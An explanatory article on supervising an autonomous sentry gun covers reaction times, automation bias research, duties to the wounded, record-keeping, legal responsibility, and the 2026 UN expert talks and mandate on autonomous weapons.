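Suppose the soldier on watch takes 15 seconds to respond: 3 to notice the alert, 6 to look at the picture, 4 to decide and 2 to press the button. He has 25 seconds to spare if the man is walking, but is 3 seconds too late if the man is running. If the man has a grenade he can throw 30 metres, he has to cover only half the distance, which takes 20 seconds at a walk and 6 at a run. A man with a rifle is already within range, so the soldier has no time to respond.

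The robot's behaviour while it waits therefore matters more than whether somebody is watching. It may hold fire until somebody approves, or go ahead unless somebody stops it. With a runner, the supervisor in the second arrangement cannot use his veto in time, so an army that reports "human oversight" in such a case is describing a supervisor who sees what the robot did only after it has happened.

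Detecting people farther away is an easier way to gain time than reacting faster. To give the soldier his 15 seconds before a runner gets within 30 metres, the sensors must detect the runner 105 metres from the post, which is 45 metres beyond the robot. Covering about three times as much ground will also produce more false alarms.

A soldier who supervises several robots quickly runs out of time again. If four robots raise an alarm together and he spends 15 seconds on each, he doesn't look at the fourth picture until 45 seconds have passed, when a man walking to the post has already reached it.

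### Automation bias

People who work with an automated aid tend to follow it when it is wrong and to overlook what it misses, a tendency called automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues gave students a simulated flying task. Those with a usually reliable aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to flag, while those with no aid missed 3 per cent of the same events.

Two 2024 experiments by Colin Holbrook and colleagues are closer to the sentry's situation. Participants saw images that might show enemies or civilians, decided whether each showed an enemy, and then heard a robot's opinion before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile. The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed with them, participants changed their minds in 58 per cent of cases in the first study and 67 per cent in the second. Their first judgements were right about 70 per cent of the time,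 and their final ones about half the time. The participants were not soldiers and nobody was in danger, so the effect could be quite different in size at a real post.

Soldiers have made the same kind of error. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after the battery's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, longer than the sentry's supervisor has to decide about a man on foot. A 2005 US Defense Science Board report found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust it.

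Knowing a little about AI does not prevent people from relying on it too much. When Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with an algorithm's help, people with a little knowledge of AI relied on the algorithm too much. This effect levelled off only among those who knew more.

A second problem is that soldiers may start to ignore the sentry's alarms. With the detector from the earlier example, a post that 20 people approach each night gets about one alarm a night, but a real attacker sets one off only about every 26 nights. A soldier who has dismissed 25 alarms may dismiss the next without looking. This is the opposite of trusting the machine too much, but the same soldier may make both errors in one week, depending on the wording of the message on the screen.

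A supervisor catches far fewer of the software's errors when he tends to make the same ones. If the software wrongly recommends the gun for 1 per cent of harmless people and the supervisor catches nine in ten of those errors, the rate falls to 0.1 per cent. If he catches only a third, it is still about 0.7 per cent. Reviewers should test the robot and its supervisor together, at night and near the end of a shift.

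The army can also hide the recommendation until the soldier has said what he sees, which delays the decision by a few seconds. It can mix staged alarms with real ones, as airport security services do with images of weapons in luggage, and count how many wrong recommendations he catches, but somebody has to disconnect the gun during the exercise.

### After the shot

The duty to collect and care for the wounded applies as soon as the robot hits somebody, whether that person is an attacker, a shepherd or unidentified. Because a person can bleed to death within minutes, the commander should decide before dark who will go out, what they will carry, and whom they will call if the post has no medic. The law does not require sending anyone if it is too dangerous, but the reason should be recorded in the log.

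The robot is also a danger to anyone who runs to help the wounded man, because that person will be moving fast across the same ground and will probably ignore a warning. The rescuer may be the man's brother, an enemy medic or one of the post's own soldiers. After any shot, the robot should therefore use only its lamp and loudspeaker until a person who has looked at the scene decides otherwise. An enemy could send a second attacker behind the first during this pause, so the soldiers have to cover the ground themselves.

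The record of the night should let an outsider reconstruct what happened. It needs the raw sensor data, the software version, the commander's settings, each estimate and its time, the warnings and their language, what the supervisor saw and did, and what the soldiers found afterwards. It should also cover approaches in which the robot held fire, because an investigator cannot judge an error rate from the shootings alone. The record should be stored where the people under investigation cannot edit it.

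States must investigate suspected war crimes, and human rights law requires a prompt and independent inquiry when police use lethal force. With a robot, investigators can replay the same data through the same software, changing one detail at a time to see what would have stopped the shot, which is impossible with a soldier. If the cause is in the software, the army should suspend use of the gun on every robot with that version on the day it finds out.

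Ukraine told the UN experts that the duty to investigate and suppress violations is customary law and not solely a state's internal matter. Other governments wanted a more limited provision. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said when presenting his draft of 3 September that the paragraph on mechanisms for investigating and suppressing violations now held only the essentials "without dictating or interfering in internal matters".

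### Who answers for it

A state is legally responsible for what its robot does in almost every case. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces" and must pay compensation if the case demands it. The people who approved the sentry, set it and switched it on belong to those forces. A victim does not have to prove that any of them meant harm, but may not find a court that will hear the claim.

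Criminal guilt is harder to establish. A commander can be guilty of wilful killing if he knows that the robot fires on people who surrender and switches it on where he expects some to surrender. A commander who relied in good faith on a sound review is not guilty merely because the robot made a rare mistake. An officer who never read the page about fog falls between these two. International courts usually require intent or knowledge for such crimes, so his carelessness may not be enough to convict him, but his own army can still punish him for neglecting his duty.

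Commanders are also responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine applies only when a subordinate commits a crime, so it covers a sergeant who deliberately removes the weapon's limits but not the actions of a robot, which cannot commit a crime.

Campaigners call the result an accountability gap. The chair of the UN experts was more reserved. In March 2026, ThePrint reported his account of the view that new rules should bridge "supposed accountability gaps" in a law that places its obligations on states and individuals. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* summarises the American position as resting on eleven principles that the experts adopted in 2019, under which humans cannot delegate their responsibility to machines. A review with figures for each condition helps apply that principle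 to a particular officer, because it shows what he knew when he approved or set the robot.

### What the United Nations experts agreed

The report that the expert group adopted on 4 September 2026 is non-binding and contains elements for a possible instrument. Human Rights Watch and Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* give 5 September as the date the talks ended, probably because the chair had proposed to "stop the clock" and continue into the night.

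The chair later summarised them for the preparatory committee, according to a United Nations transcript. They describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is and confirm that humanitarian law applies, along with related prohibitions. They require "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law, and set out how people are to exercise it. They also list measures against risk over the weapon's life, including the one on machine learning, and cover responsibility and accountability. He did not mention minimum force towards enemy fighters.

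Much of the bargaining was over single words. The draft had referred to human judgement and control. According to another United Nations transcript, when the order of those two terms changed, Greece said that it preferred the original but could accept the new wording because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey stated for the record that "must" in the elements refers only to obligations that a state already has.

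Human Rights Watch thinks Russia and the United States, among others, weakened the text. It no longer mentions ethical considerations or the design and development of weapons, and it covers only humanitarian law, whereas earlier versions covered all international law. The narrower legal scope matters for the sentry because the text will not help a reviewer apply the stricter standard for police work.

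### The two-year mandate

The experts recommended that the convention's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide how to continue. The conference met in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November. It gave the group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to these weapons, together with other possible measures. According to Anews, the group is to recommend in 2028 what legal form the instrument should take.

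Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for one year of negotiations on a binding protocol, before the weapons become entrenched in military practice. By September, 70 of the convention's 128 parties supported negotiations. Austria had warned the preparatory committee that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not resolve the open questions, and that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. The ICRC also wants binding rules, including a ban on targeting people.

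Russia told the same committee that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. In its view, existing law applies in full, autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and each state should choose its own forms of human control. Reuters reports that the United States also prefers national guidelines and sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement. Turkey does not want the experts' work to become the basis of a binding instrument. These governments can reasonably argue that a treaty written now might lock in the wrong technical limits, but their argument would be more persuasive if they published the results of their own reviews.

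Britain and China took positions somewhere in between. Britain praised the elements and wanted a mandate with broad support inside the convention. China asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate. In 2022 it had proposed that states prohibit only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, such as those that nobody can stop once they have started. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* treats the underlying question of whether existing rules are enough as one that states have yet to settle.

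LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that Russia prolonged the November talks to resist stricter limits. It lists Ukraine, which has more recent experience of drone warfare than almost any other state, among the countries that supported or would have accepted a protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and told reporters that a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews. Stop Killer Robots complained that the conference had shut observers out of many discussions.

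If the experts cannot agree by 2028, supporters could take the matter to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. A treaty adopted there would bind only the states that joined it, and Russia and the United States might well stay out.
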